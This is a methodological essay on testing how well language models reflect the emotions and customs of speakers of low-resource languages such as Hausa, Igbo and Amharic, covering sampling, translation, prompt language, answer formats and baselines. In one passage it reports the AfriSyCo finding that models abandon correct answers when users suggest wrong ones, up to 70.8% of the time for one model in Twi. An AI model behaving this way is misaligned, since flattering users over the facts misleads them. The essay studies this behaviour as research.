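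Here $\hat{p}$ is the share in the sample (0.444), $n$ is the number of speakers (18), and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, meaning that about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true share. The result is 0.454 ± 0.209, or about 25% to 66%. This range is too wide to show whether most Hausa speakers would reject the answer or a clear majority would accept it.

Eighteen speakers give a more precise estimate when nearly all of them agree. If none of them accepts an answer, as happened with the one about the ward, the interval runs only from 0% to 18%.

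For a margin of 10 percentage points either way, the usual calculation assumes the least favourable case, in which opinion is evenly split:

$$n = \frac{z^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.10^2} = \frac{0.96}{0.01} \approx 96$$

Halving the margin of error to 5 points takes four times as many people, about 384. To compare women with men, or villagers with city-dwellers, a researcher needs roughly 96 people in each group just to estimate each group's share to within 10 points.

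These formulas assume that every member of the community had the same chance of being sampled, and they account only for random sampling error. If Müller-Eberstein and colleagues had recruited 630 people through the same universities, their intervals would have been much narrower, but the results would still have described Danes who hear about studies at universities. A smaller sample with quotas for age, region and schooling may be more informative than a large sample of the people who were easiest to reach.

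### More speakers or more questions

The Hausa study collected up to 666 ratings, which sounds like a large sample. But each person supplied 37 of them, and ratings by one person are not independent. Someone who is strict about the first answer will probably be strict about the rest, so the 37th rating adds less than a rating from somebody new. A common approximation for the number of independent ratings that a sample is worth is

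$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the total number of ratings, $m$ is the number per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. With a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the 666 ratings are worth about 145. With 0.3, they are worth 56. Ahmad and colleagues do not report this correlation, so these are only illustrations.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect with existing data. They simulated a comparison of two models, made one worse by randomly altering 30% of its answers, and checked how many ratings a statistical test needed to detect the difference. One data set consisted of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. For this data set, the test needed 500 ratings to detect a difference in accuracy when the simulation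 ignored who had given which rating, but 2,500 when it kept the raters' batches together.

With a fixed budget, more speakers means fewer questions. For the price of the Hausa study's 666 ratings, 96 speakers could have rated about seven answers each. Research seems divided on whether that would be a better use of the money. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using fewer items with more responses each, sometimes as many as 100, can make a comparison of two models more reproducible. But *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used three collections of emotion labels, found that spreading a budget over more items was better in all 15 of its comparisons. A second extra label on the same item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first extra one.

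The two results are compatible because the studies had different aims. The emotion study was designed to predict a panel's labels across a whole collection, and seeing many items helps with that. The earlier study was designed to reach a verdict on two models that would hold if someone repeated the test. A researcher who wants to find out which topics a model gets wrong should therefore ask many questions, even if only a few speakers answer each one. To estimate what share of a community would accept an answer, it is better to ask fewer questions of more people. Pandita and colleagues found something similar. In two of their data sets, 1,000 ratings could be enough for tests that compared the whole spread of opinion instead of just the majority view, but only with 40 to 100 raters per item, which limits such a test to between 10 and 25 items.

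*Who and What?* (2026) notes that a rater pool that reflects a whole population requires many people per item, which poorly funded research groups may be unable to afford. These groups are often the closest to the community.

### Do outsiders read emotion differently?

Speakers of low-resource languages can be hard to find on the platforms where researchers usually recruit. *CULEMO* (2025), a test of emotional understanding in several countries, used Amazon's Mechanical Turk for most languages but had to recruit Amharic speakers locally. Outsiders who can read the text, perhaps in translation, would be much easier to recruit, but they could replace speakers from the community only if they saw the same emotions in it.

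Evidence suggests that people who speak a dialect and people who don't read emotion in it differently. Dorn and colleagues had 12 people label the emotions in 875 tweets, about half of which had many features of African American Vernacular English. Three of the raters were African American speakers of the dialect and nine did not speak it. The speakers generally saw more emotion in the tweets, but the non-speakers saw more disgust in those heavy in dialect. The groups also differed significantly on sadness, anger and fear. Swearing influenced the non-speakers' labels more, which suggests that they took some friendly or casual profanity at face value.

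However, three insiders are very few, and Dorn and colleagues acknowledge that a small sample cannot represent the whole group. Their significance test also compared labels rather than people, so one unusual insider could account for part of the difference. The finding is still a good reason not to rely on outsiders, but it doesn't reliably estimate how wrong they would be.

A larger study addresses the question, but with six language models in place of human readers. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) used descriptions of emotional events that students from 15 countries had written about their own lives for a survey in the 1990s. For each of 5,250 events, the researchers told a model "You are a person from Zambia", or from one of the other countries, and asked which of seven emotions it would feel. They found that the writer's country mattered more than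 the country assigned to the model.

GPT-4o's average accuracy, measured against the emotion the writer had reported, varied only from 72% to 75% with the nationality it was told to adopt. It varied much more with the writer's country, from 62% for China to 80% for Austria and Malawi. The narrow range across adopted nationalities could mean that readers from different countries would agree, or that the model's answers change little whatever nationality it is told to adopt. The study had no human readers, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. The differences between writers' countries are also hard to interpret, because the accounts were all in English, often translated, and some may have lost more in translation than others.

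*CULEMO* used human labellers, with at least five native speakers from each country labelling every event. The majority labels from India differed from those of the other countries. This is better evidence about human readers, and it supports recruiting them from the community being studied.

### Pay, consent and control of the data

Participants do skilled work, and pay affects who can afford to take part. Bhagat and colleagues paid 1,000 rupees for two hours of annotation. *CULEMO* paid $12 an hour and reports a $9 minimum on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. The same dollar rate can be generous in one country and low in another, so researchers should compare it with local wages for similar work.

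Consent is more complicated in a small community because the details that make a sample easy to assess, such as village, age and religion, can also identify a person. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues asked only for region, age range and gender, made each optional, and kept the study anonymous. Even so, 94% of participants gave the information.

Researchers also have to decide who controls the answers afterwards. The Igbo study obtained informed consent, paid its contributors and plans to release its data under open licences. Open data lets outsiders check the results, but it also lets any company train a model on the questions. A high score may then show only that the model has memorised them, and contributors can't withdraw their answers after that. As a compromise, a community organisation could keep part of the test private and run it on request. At a minimum, the consent form should say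 whether companies may train models on what people write.

### Speakers who ask a chatbot

If some speakers use a chatbot to write their answers, a test that compares those answers with a model's is partly comparing one model with another, and the tested model will look closer to the community than it is. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written answers are more uniform than human ones, so they would also hide disagreement among speakers.

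The problem appears to be limited so far. Stanford's business school describes a survey of about 800 people on Prolific, in which about two-thirds said they had never used a language model to answer open-ended questions and about a quarter said they sometimes did. The share of answers affected seems to be much lower. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study that flagged under 1% of some 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study and built its detector. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) also found that few submissions involved AI. Most of those that did came from a small number of participants, though they were routinely approved.

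Rates of AI use may be higher in studies of low-resource languages. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Britain and Canada, most of whom presumably write English with ease. In the Stanford survey, the most common reason people gave for using AI was that they needed help expressing their thoughts, and a Hausa speaker who has to describe a feeling in English has more reason to want that help. If a chatbot correcting the grammar turns "I will be very angry" into "I would feel somewhat upset", it has changed what the researchers wanted to measure.

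Researchers can ask participants not to use chatbots, as *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) did in one version of its survey. They can also look for suspicious patterns across all of a person's answers, which *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* found informative. For a sample of only 18 people, the simplest safeguard is probably to interview them in their own language and record what they say.

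## Writing the questions and prompting the model

Speakers and the model have to answer the same questions, but a question that suits one may not suit the other. Researchers also decide which language to ask the model in, what form its answer should take and how many times to ask. Any of these decisions can change a model's score by more than the gap between two competing models.

### Who writes the questions

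Havaldar and colleagues drew their questions from psychological research on situations that people in different cultures respond to differently, such as guests keeping their shoes on indoors. The questions therefore cover real differences, but only those that psychologists have studied. Havaldar and colleagues wrote the questions for a study of English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, but Hausa speakers later answered many of them.

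Speakers can also write the questions. For *BLEND*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected questions about everyday life from at least two native speakers in each of 16 countries and regions, including Northern Nigeria. They kept 500, put them into a shared format ("What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?") and gave them all to speakers in every country and region. If each region contributed equally, only about 31 of the questions that Hausa speakers answered came from Northern Nigeria.

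Some of the other questions fitted some cultures badly. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* criticises the test for asking about the main dish for Thanksgiving and about Halloween celebrations in Northern Nigeria, where communities observe neither. Both questions are in the collection, but speakers could answer "not applicable to our culture", as all five did for both questions in the published answers from Algeria. Myung and colleagues also dropped a question from their multiple-choice version if even one region had marked it that way. The test therefore doesn't assume that communities in Northern Nigeria observe these holidays, though the questions still take up speakers' time.

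Frequent "I don't know" answers are a less visible sign that questions fit a community poorly. Northern Nigeria had the highest rate, with 1.9 such answers per question, compared with 0.4 in South Korea. Myung and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar sports and holidays explain these answers, although the choice of speakers may also have contributed.

To compare all 16 regions with a shared list, Myung and colleagues also removed questions that could apply to only one region. They would probably have removed a question about *kunya*. Ranking countries requires shared questions, but questions from Hausa speakers are better for finding out whether a model misrepresents them.

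### What translation leaves out

Translating an English test is cheaper than writing a new one, but even a perfect translation can produce a conversation that nobody in the community would have. *Multilingual, Not Multicultural* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a birthday. An American might say "I hope you get lots of gifts!", while a Korean might ask whether the person had seaweed soup that morning. The soup is a birthday tradition, so the question is a warm way to acknowledge the day. A translated American test would never reveal whether a model mistakes it for an ordinary question about breakfast.

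Lee and colleagues therefore rebuilt part of EmpatheticDialogues, a widely used English collection of conversations about emotional situations. GPT-4o first translated it into Korean. Two of the researchers, both native Koreans, then sorted the dialogues into those that worked as they were, those that needed changes and those too American to keep. An earlier Korean project that sorted American scenarios in this way had found no Korean equivalent for about 30% of them. The two researchers produced 1,280 dialogues, 40 for each of 32 emotions. Each rebuilt half and checked the other half, and they resolved every disagreement through discussion.

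Adapting English dialogues can't cover emotions that are missing from the English collection. Lee and colleagues wrote 80 new dialogues for two such emotions, *jeong* and *han*. *Jeong* is a deep bond that grows out of shared experience and mutual care. *Han* combines suffering, resilience and unfulfilled longing, and Koreans associate it with their country's history.

Five models then had to name the emotion in each dialogue. On the 32 shared emotions, their average accuracy was 36.8% for the English originals and 32.7% for the Korean versions. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to culture, but they acknowledge that they changed the language and the content together, so the models' weaker Korean could also explain it. Also testing the models on the literal translations that GPT-4o had already produced would have helped to separate the two explanations. A model that did well on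 those but badly on the rebuilt dialogues would be struggling with more than the language.

When the list of possible emotions included only the bare words *jeong* and *han*, the models almost never chose them correctly. Dictionary definitions in Korean helped most, but recognition still reached only 17.7% for *jeong* and 13.5% for *han*. Without a human baseline, it is hard to tell how much of this failure is due to the models. The dictionary describes *jeong* partly as a feeling of love or affinity, so some Koreans who had to pick one label from 34 might well have chosen "caring".

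Lee and colleagues also note that the 1,280 adapted dialogues are still built around English situations. A situation that arises only in Korean life has no English original to adapt, so it can enter the test only if a Korean thinks of it.

### Correct translations with different force

Even when a question needs no cultural adaptation, the translator's choice of words may affect the answer. One of Havaldar and colleagues' questions asks how you would feel about turning down food that a neighbour offers. A translator could correctly choose a verb closer to "decline" or one closer to "refuse", but a speaker might feel guilty about refusing and feel little about declining. Translating the question back into English, a common check, may not expose the difference, since either verb can come back as "turn down".

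Native speakers can disagree about such shades of meaning. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) studied whether models abandon a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. The prompts, in Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Twi and Yoruba, had to express the suggestion with the right degree of certainty. Two independent reviews by native speakers agreed on whether to accept or revise 29 of the 36 prompts, and produced identical final wording for 23. Some disagreements were about grammar and others about how certain a sentence sounded. Awuni and colleagues resolved them all, but warn that their review does not establish that the prompts have equal force across languages.

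Instructions to the model need the same care as the questions. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* mentions in its appendix that a linguist later found minor phrasing issues in the Igbo instructions, but at least one looks more than minor. The English prompt tells the model not to include extra commentary, while the Igbo version opens that instruction with *Echefula*, which normally means "do not forget". Read literally, it reminds the model to add other words. The Igbo version uses the same verb where the English tells the model not to fall back on general Nigerian or African answers.

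Researchers can show each version of a question to a few speakers of its language and ask how rude, serious or certain it sounds. If the English version describes a small slight and the Hausa version a public insult, different answers to them are not evidence of a fault in the model.

### Prompt language and context lines

Havaldar and colleagues ran an early experiment on how to tell a model which culture to answer from. They report putting 19 questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although their printed list has 18. As with the question about confronting a friend, one version of each was in English with a context line, and the other was a translation without that line.

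Eight volunteers, two each for English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant the answer was fully what one would expect from a native speaker. A single rating covered both the answer's content and its phrasing. For Chinese and Japanese, the answers scored lower when the translated prompt replaced the context line. Havaldar and colleagues concluded that prompting the models in another language was not enough to make them follow the norms of its speakers.

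The design leaves other explanations open, because the two versions differ in two ways:

| | Prompt in English | Prompt in Chinese or Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| With "You live in..." | tested | not tested |
| Without it | not tested | tested |

The lower scores could come from the missing line, the change of language or a poor translation. Filling in the top right cell would show whether the line restores the score. The comparison between languages is weaker still, because each language had its own pair of volunteers and the English pair may have been more generous. The models are also long out of date, so the study is now mainly useful as a design to improve on.

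Newer evidence suggests that prompt language does influence which culture a model assumes. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, based on real chatbot conversations. They left out all cultural references and put each request to five small and medium-sized models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. An automatic judge gave consistently lower scores to the answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew.

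To check whether the judge was just harsher on Hindi text, Jain and Chopra translated some of the English answers into Hindi and some of the Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, so the Hindi ones were probably worse.

They then translated all the answers into English and had the judge assign each to a culture. It assigned most of them to the culture associated with the prompt's language. Traces of the original language may have survived translation and helped the judge, and no speakers checked its decisions. Still, the finding is compatible with Havaldar and colleagues' result, because an answer to a Hindi prompt could mention Indian schools and prices and still have an American emotional tone.

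For low-resource languages, asking in the community's own language often lowers the score. Myung and colleagues found that models answered questions about Spain and China better in Spanish and Chinese, but questions about Azerbaijan, West Java and Ethiopia better in English. Average accuracy was 79% for questions about the United States in English, 21% for Northern Nigeria in Hausa and 12% for Ethiopia in Amharic. Scoring may explain part of this gap, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched one a speaker had given, and Myung and colleagues say their software missed some variants of words.

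An English test can make a model look better than it would to someone who writes to it in Hausa. A Hausa test measures knowledge of the culture and command of the language together, so researchers need to run both tests to tell whether a model's errors come from poor knowledge of the culture or poor Hausa.

The prompt language also cannot distinguish between communities that share it. Myung and colleagues named North Korea in their questions about the country, but GPT-4 often answered from a South Korean perspective. Words found only in the South appeared in 18% of the wrong answers they examined for North Korea. A Hausa prompt could produce Nigerian answers for a speaker in Niger, even with a context line.

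*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* used personas, which are descriptions of the person the model should answer as, to test whether a more detailed context line helps. The five personas included a teenage boy, a widow and a professor, and each could come from Imo or Ebonyi, two Igbo-speaking states. On multiple-choice questions, the personas raised accuracy by 10.4 percentage points for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 1.6 points for GPT-4o mini, hardly changed it for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and lowered it by 5.5 points for AfriqueQwen 14B, a model trained specifically for African languages. Even the least effective persona for LLaMA 3.1 8B added 8 points, so that model's gain seems to have come more from the longer prompt than from any particular identity.

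Switching the state between Imo and Ebonyi made a difference of at most 0.6 points. The researchers note that the correct option was the same for both, although they first interpret the result as evidence that models attach no meaning to the two states. Even a model with perfect knowledge of both states would have shown no difference, so testing regional knowledge requires questions whose correct answers differ by region.

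### Multiple choice and open answers

The Igbo benchmark, CAB-Igbo, is most informative about answer format because it uses the same 296 questions in two versions. The model picks one of four options in the multiple-choice version and explains the answer in two to four sentences in the open version.

Each wrong option represents one kind of mistake:

| Kind of mistake | What the option does | Number of options |
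|---|---|---|
| Western default | explains the custom through Western assumptions such as individualism | 292 |
| Shallow description | gets the surface right but misses the meaning | 256 |
| Ethnolinguistic substitution | replaces the Igbo custom with a Yoruba or Hausa one | 174 |
| Pan-African generalisation | uses a broad stereotype about Africa | 166 |

This design is clever because a wrong choice suggests why the model made the mistake. But it works only if models make enough mistakes. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 99.2% on the English version, which is two or three wrong choices in 296.

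Some options may be too easy to reject. One question concerns a proverb about sharing resources with the extended family before the nuclear family. The Western option calls for strictly equal individual portions in the name of "absolute egalitarianism". Someone who had never heard of the Igbo could guess that a traditional proverb doesn't mean this.

The models did far worse on open answers than on multiple choice. A linguist scored the open answers for 59 of the questions, each asked with three combinations of English and Igbo. On these questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97.2% and 26.0%, and no other model gave a fully correct explanation more than 4.5% of the time.

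Blind guessing can't account for this gap. If GPT-4o mini knew a share $k$ of the answers and guessed at random among four options for the rest, its expected score would be

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.87$$

which gives $k = 0.83$. If it had known only 2.3% of the answers, it would have scored about 27%. It must therefore have had partial knowledge or been able to rule out options, perhaps from their wording.

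The explanations also had to meet a higher standard than the multiple-choice answers. A model could answer a multiple-choice question by recognising the best of four statements, but an explanation counted as fully correct only if it was completely accurate and specific to Igbo culture. The linguist had to give the lower score when in doubt. A second linguist might have judged more than 2.3% of GPT-4o mini's explanations fully correct, but would have had to be very lenient to bring that figure up to the model's multiple-choice score.

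Multiple-choice questions can still be useful for comparing how well models know different cultures. Across Myung and colleagues' 16 regions, average scores on multiple-choice and short-answer questions in English had a correlation of 0.98. The models scored best on the same cultures in both formats, though the two formats gave different estimates of how much the models knew.

The effect of prompt language depended on the format too. These are some of the multiple-choice scores from the Igbo study, which include the runs with personas:

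| Prompt | LLaMA 3.3 70B | AfriqueQwen 14B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in English | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| English instructions, Igbo question | 91.6% | 90.7% | 90.2% | 97.4% |
| All in Igbo | 46.1% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

LLaMA 3.3 70B's score fell by half between the last two rows. The questions and options were in Igbo in both, and only the instructions and persona descriptions changed. The model's knowledge of Igbo culture was the same in both, so it probably had trouble with the instructions, which were also faulty.

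In the open answers, asking in Igbo mostly reduced fluency. The accuracy of the cultural content did not change significantly for six of the eight models, mainly because it was already very low in English. LLaMA 3.1 8B became significantly less accurate when the question was in Igbo, but Gemini's average accuracy score rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.58 with an Igbo question, and to 0.78 when the instructions were also in Igbo. The rise from 0.58 to 0.78 may be partly due to the instruction that seems to call for extra words, but the larger rise from 0.24 to 0.58 can't be, because the instructions were still in English. So models don't always answer more accurately about a small culture when the question is in English.

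Tests such as *CULEMO* ask the model to pick an emotion from a fixed list, which makes answers easy to compare but prevents a speaker or model from giving an emotion that isn't listed. Opening the answer with "I would feel..." is also restrictive, because the sentence has to name a feeling. A Hausa speaker might express *kunya* by looking down and saying nothing, which is hard to convey in that format.

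### Asking more than once

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, and a parameter called temperature sets how much. At zero, the model always takes the most likely next word, so repeated runs give much the same answer. The Igbo researchers used this setting, which makes their results easier to reproduce. Higher temperatures are closer to what most users experience, but the answers vary, so researchers need to collect several. Jain and Chopra collected ten for each combination of request, language and model.

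Multiple-choice answers can also depend on the order of the options. When the Igbo researchers shuffled the options once, accuracy fell significantly for four of the eight models, including Gemini and GPT-4o mini. Awuni and colleagues tested factual knowledge. After collecting 1,415 correct answers, they asked the same questions again with the options reordered. Only 611 of the new answers (43%) were both readable and correct.

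Wording can matter even more. In one of Awuni and colleagues' tests in Twi, a language of Ghana, the model Qwen3-8B adopted the user's wrong suggestion 70.8% of the time, but only 4.2% of the time when they paraphrased the user's message. This was their most extreme case, and it concerned facts rather than feelings. Still, a researcher who tried only one wording would not have known how much the result depended on it.

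Personas seem unreliable in the same way. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* cites Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell's *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) among the evidence that persona prompts give highly unstable results across languages. The Igbo results fit this, since the same ten personas helped some models and hurt others.

A difference between two prompt languages may be no larger than what any small change to the prompt would cause. Jain and Chopra checked this for Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions about cultural facts. Adding random strings of characters to the questions lowered accuracy, but it made little difference which string they added, while changing the language made a significant difference. Random strings are a fairly weak comparison, however, because they leave the wording intact. Using several paraphrases in each language would be better.

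Asking the same question twenty times does not solve the problem of wording. Suppose researchers use $W$ wordings of a question and collect $S$ answers to each. If scores vary between wordings with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, and between answers to the same wording with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{WS}}$$

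For illustration, suppose ratings run from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w = 0.5$ between wordings and $\sigma_s = 0.8$ between repeated answers to the same wording. Twenty answers to one wording give a standard error of 0.53, while five answers to each of four wordings give 0.31. Repeating a single wording more times cannot bring the error below 0.5.

In one experiment from Awuni and colleagues' data, a user's assertive tone made models adopt the suggested answer 30.4 percentage points more often, on average over three wordings. The 95% confidence interval widened from between 28.4 and 32.3 to between 20.7 and 42.0 when it reflected the choice of wordings as well as the choice of questions.

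Technical limits also need checking. In the Igbo study, GPT-OSS 20B, which reasons at length before it answers, often used up its limit of 300 tokens (pieces of words) and returned nothing. The researchers had to count these blanks as mistakes, so its accuracy was 12.9% when the question was in Igbo and the instructions were in English. Across all the questions it did answer, its accuracy was 97.0%.

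### An example: a pupil and a teacher's name

Suppose the question about a student who calls a teacher by first name is meant for Hausa teachers in Kano. The first step is to ask a few of them to describe the situation. They might point out that pupils often say a teacher's name, but after the title, as in *Malam Musa*. "Calls you by your first name" would then be ambiguous, and a better question would be: "A pupil calls you Musa, without Malam, in front of the class. How would you feel, and what would you do?" Asking what they would do lets people describe a reaction without naming an emotion.

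One speaker translates the question about the pupil into Hausa, and other speakers judge how disrespectful the pupil sounds in each language. If the pupil seems to be shouting in the Hausa version but only forgetful in the English one, the translator revises the Hausa.

The researchers then prepare four prompts, two in English and two in Hausa, with one in each language including the line "You are a Hausa teacher in Kano." These cover all four combinations of language and persona, whereas Havaldar and colleagues' design covered only two.

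The model first answers in its own words. In a separate conversation, so that the options can't influence the open answer, it chooses from a list. If most of the teachers say that they would feel insulted, the options could be:

| Option | What choosing it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Insulted, and I would correct the pupil | agreement with most of the teachers |
| Pleased that the pupil feels at ease with me | a Western default |
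| Angry, because African children must never question an elder | a stereotype about Africa |
| A little sad, because titles are an old tradition | knowledge of the custom without its force |

The third option needs more work, because the word "never" makes it easy to guess that it is wrong. The teachers should also confirm that none of them would choose one of the "wrong" answers.

Finally, the researchers write three versions of the question in each language. With four prompts and five answers to each, that makes 60 open answers. For the multiple-choice version, they rotate the options so that each appears once in every position, which adds 48 answers. A computer can produce all 108 in minutes, but 60 answers to one question are too many for each of the 18 teachers to read. If each teacher rates five chosen at random, every prompt gets about 22 ratings, enough to notice a large difference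 between asking in English and asking in Hausa.

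## Comparing chosen emotions and survey answers

If the teachers in Kano and the model choose from the same four options, researchers can count how often their choices match. Unlike BERTScore and METEOR, this count doesn't depend on the length or wording of an answer. But it is easy to misread, because a model with no information about a group of people can still match many of their choices.

### One event, six countries

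*CULEMO* consists of 400 questions about everyday events. People in the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico answered them in their own languages. Amharic, the language used for Ethiopia, is the most clearly low-resource of the test languages. One question is how you would feel if someone handed over money with the left hand, and another is how you would feel if someone called an elder by first name without a title. The researchers collected the events in English, partly from the web and from language models, then translated them with Google Translate and had native speakers check the translations.

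People chose one of six labels: joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral. The guidelines put shame under guilt, so the test can't show whether a model confuses the two. Five annotators labelled each event, and the final label was the one at least three of them chose. If no label had a majority, two more people voted. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers required annotators to live in the country and assumed that residents were natives or had adopted the culture. The Hausa study was stricter and required participants to identify as Hausa.

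Eleven models then chose from the same six labels, given a context line such as "You live in Ethiopia". For six of these models, the table shows the percentage of events for which the model chose the same label as the people. Where there are two figures, the first is for English prompts and the second for prompts in Arabic, German, Amharic, Hindi or Spanish.

| Model | US | UAE | Germany | Ethiopia | India | Mexico |
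|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 | 55 / 48 | 51 / 50 | 54 / 29 | 40 / 40 | 64 / 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56 | 56 / 56 | 46 / 48 | 51 / 51 | 41 / 41 | 62 / 64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 48 / 54 | 46 / 42 | 51 / 49 | 40 / 36 | 58 / 61 |
| Aya-101 | 60 | 60 / 43 | 68 / 43 | 52 / 34 | 39 / 34 | 56 / 48 |
| Ministral-8B | 65 | 61 / 6 | 58 / 72 | 49 / 23 | 39 / 19 | 57 / 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 52 / 47 | 48 / 39 | 48 / 14 | 37 / 34 | 56 / 57 |

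Some of the lowest scores probably have little to do with culture. Guessing at random among six labels would be right 17% of the time, so Ministral-8B's 6% in Arabic suggests that it often failed to return a label from the list. For Ethiopia, switching from English to Amharic lowered GPT-4's score by 25 points but did not lower Gemini's.

The researchers also ran the test without the context line. In their tables, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in Amharic with the country named and 53% without it, and GPT-4 scored 40% in Hindi with it and 41% without it. These scores contradict their statement that naming the country raised Claude's score by 9 points and GPT-4's by 21.

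GPT-4's printed answers may help explain why the line made so little difference. For six of the seven example questions, it chose the same emotion for all six countries. When told that it lived in Ethiopia, it said it would feel angry if its parents arranged its marriage without its input, but the Ethiopian label was neutral. It chose neutral for someone wearing black to a wedding, where the Ethiopian label was anger.

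### A program that always answers "neutral"

In *CULEMO*, 87% of the German labels are neutral. A program that answered "neutral" to every question would therefore score 87%, while the best model scored 72%. In the Arabic data, 58% of the labels are neutral, and the best score with Arabic prompts was about 59%, from a model that was not given the context line. With 400 questions, the margin of error on such a score is about 5 points either way, so a one-point difference is too small to be meaningful.

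In the United States, 50.5% of the labels are neutral. *CULEMO* doesn't report this share for Mexico, Ethiopia or India, but it does report how often each pair of countries' labels agree, which gives a rough estimate. Nearly all German labels are neutral, so a country's labels should agree with Germany's about as often as they are neutral. This holds for the two countries where it can be checked, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, whose labels agree with Germany's 55% and 50% of the time. The agreement rates for Mexico, Ethiopia and India are 48%, 44% and 29%.

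| Country | Always "neutral" | Best model, either prompt language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | about 48% | 65% | about +17 |
| US | 50.5% | 65% | +14.5 |
| India | about 29% | 41% | about +12 |
| Ethiopia | about 44% | 54% | about +10 |
| UAE | 58% | 61% | +3 |
| Germany | 87% | 72% | −15 |

The researchers concluded that models represent the United States, Mexico and Germany better than the UAE, Ethiopia and India. After this check, Germany drops from first place to last and India is close to the United States, though India's difference would shrink if another label turned out to be more common there than "neutral". The estimates are too rough to support a new ranking, but they do show that the original ranking depends heavily on how often each country's annotators chose "neutral".

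Another problem with that ranking is that it came from English prompts without a context line, so the question was the same for all six countries and the model's answer should have been too. The differences between countries then come entirely from the human labels. They may show which country's labels a model's default answers resemble, but not whether the model can answer as an Ethiopian when asked to.

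The German labels look odd. When asked how they would feel about being accepted as a medical student, annotators in the other five countries chose joy, while the German majority chose neutral. German annotators may have used "neutral" for anything short of strong emotion, or clicked through quickly. Either explanation seems more likely than Germans being indifferent to good news.

Scoring below the constant answer does not prove that a model knows nothing about Germany, since a model that names any emotions at all will lose points there. Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for this:

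$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the model assigned labels at random but used each one as often as it does now. A model that always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0. Suppose that Ministral-8B called 70% of the German events neutral and divided the rest evenly among the other five labels. Then $p_e$ would be 0.70 × 0.87 + 0.06 × 0.13, or about 0.62, and its observed agreement of 72% would give a kappa of 0.27. That would be modest evidence of skill, which the raw score doesn't show.

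Researchers can also calculate accuracy separately for each label and average the results. Always answering "neutral" then gets 100% on neutral events and 0% on the other five kinds, for an average of 17%. But in Germany only about 52 events have a label other than neutral, or about ten per emotion, so a few lucky answers could change the average a lot. In a second test, the researchers sorted the emotions into positive, negative and neutral. The neutral share stayed at 87%, so always answering "neutral" would still have beaten the best German score of 73%.

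Another country's labels provide a different baseline. Ethiopian and Emirati labels agreed on 55% of events, so someone who knew nothing about Ethiopia could have copied the Emirati labels and scored 55%, one point more than GPT-4.

### Scenes that cultures read differently

Copying a neighbour's answers works less well if the test contains only events that people in different cultures react to differently. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) built such a test, CEDAR, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. Including Swahili makes it relevant to low-resource languages, though Swahili has many speakers and more text than most African languages. In one scene, a party guest wraps a gift in black paper. The label is surprise in English and embarrassment in Swahili.

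To find these scenes, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4.5 write roughly 42,000 short stories, each with a question about the main character's feelings. Three models predicted the emotion in each language. The researchers discarded stories on which all three models disagreed within a language, and stories that received the same prediction in every language. They grouped the remaining 7,000 or so by similarity and kept the story in each group with the greatest predicted difference between languages. This left 1,166 stories, plus 400 scenes with pictures. At least five native speakers per language then chose the final label from 14 emotions.

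People assigned the final labels, but three models selected which scenes they saw. If Swahili speakers react to an event in a way that none of the models predicts, people probably never got to label it. The test is therefore likely to miss some of the most serious misrepresentation. Two of the three models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also among the 17 that Dai and colleagues tested.

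The list of emotions also leaves out much of what separates engaging from disengaging emotions, because it includes embarrassment but not shame, guilt or pride. The Swahili answer about the gift, *ninaona aibu*, could also mean "I feel ashamed".

Unlike *CULEMO*, the CEDAR paper lists how often each label occurs in each language, so anyone can do the constant-answer check exactly. These are some results for the written stories:

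| | English | Swahili | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | contentment | happiness | embarrassment |
| Score for always giving it | 22.6% | 18.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 50.4% | 43.0% |
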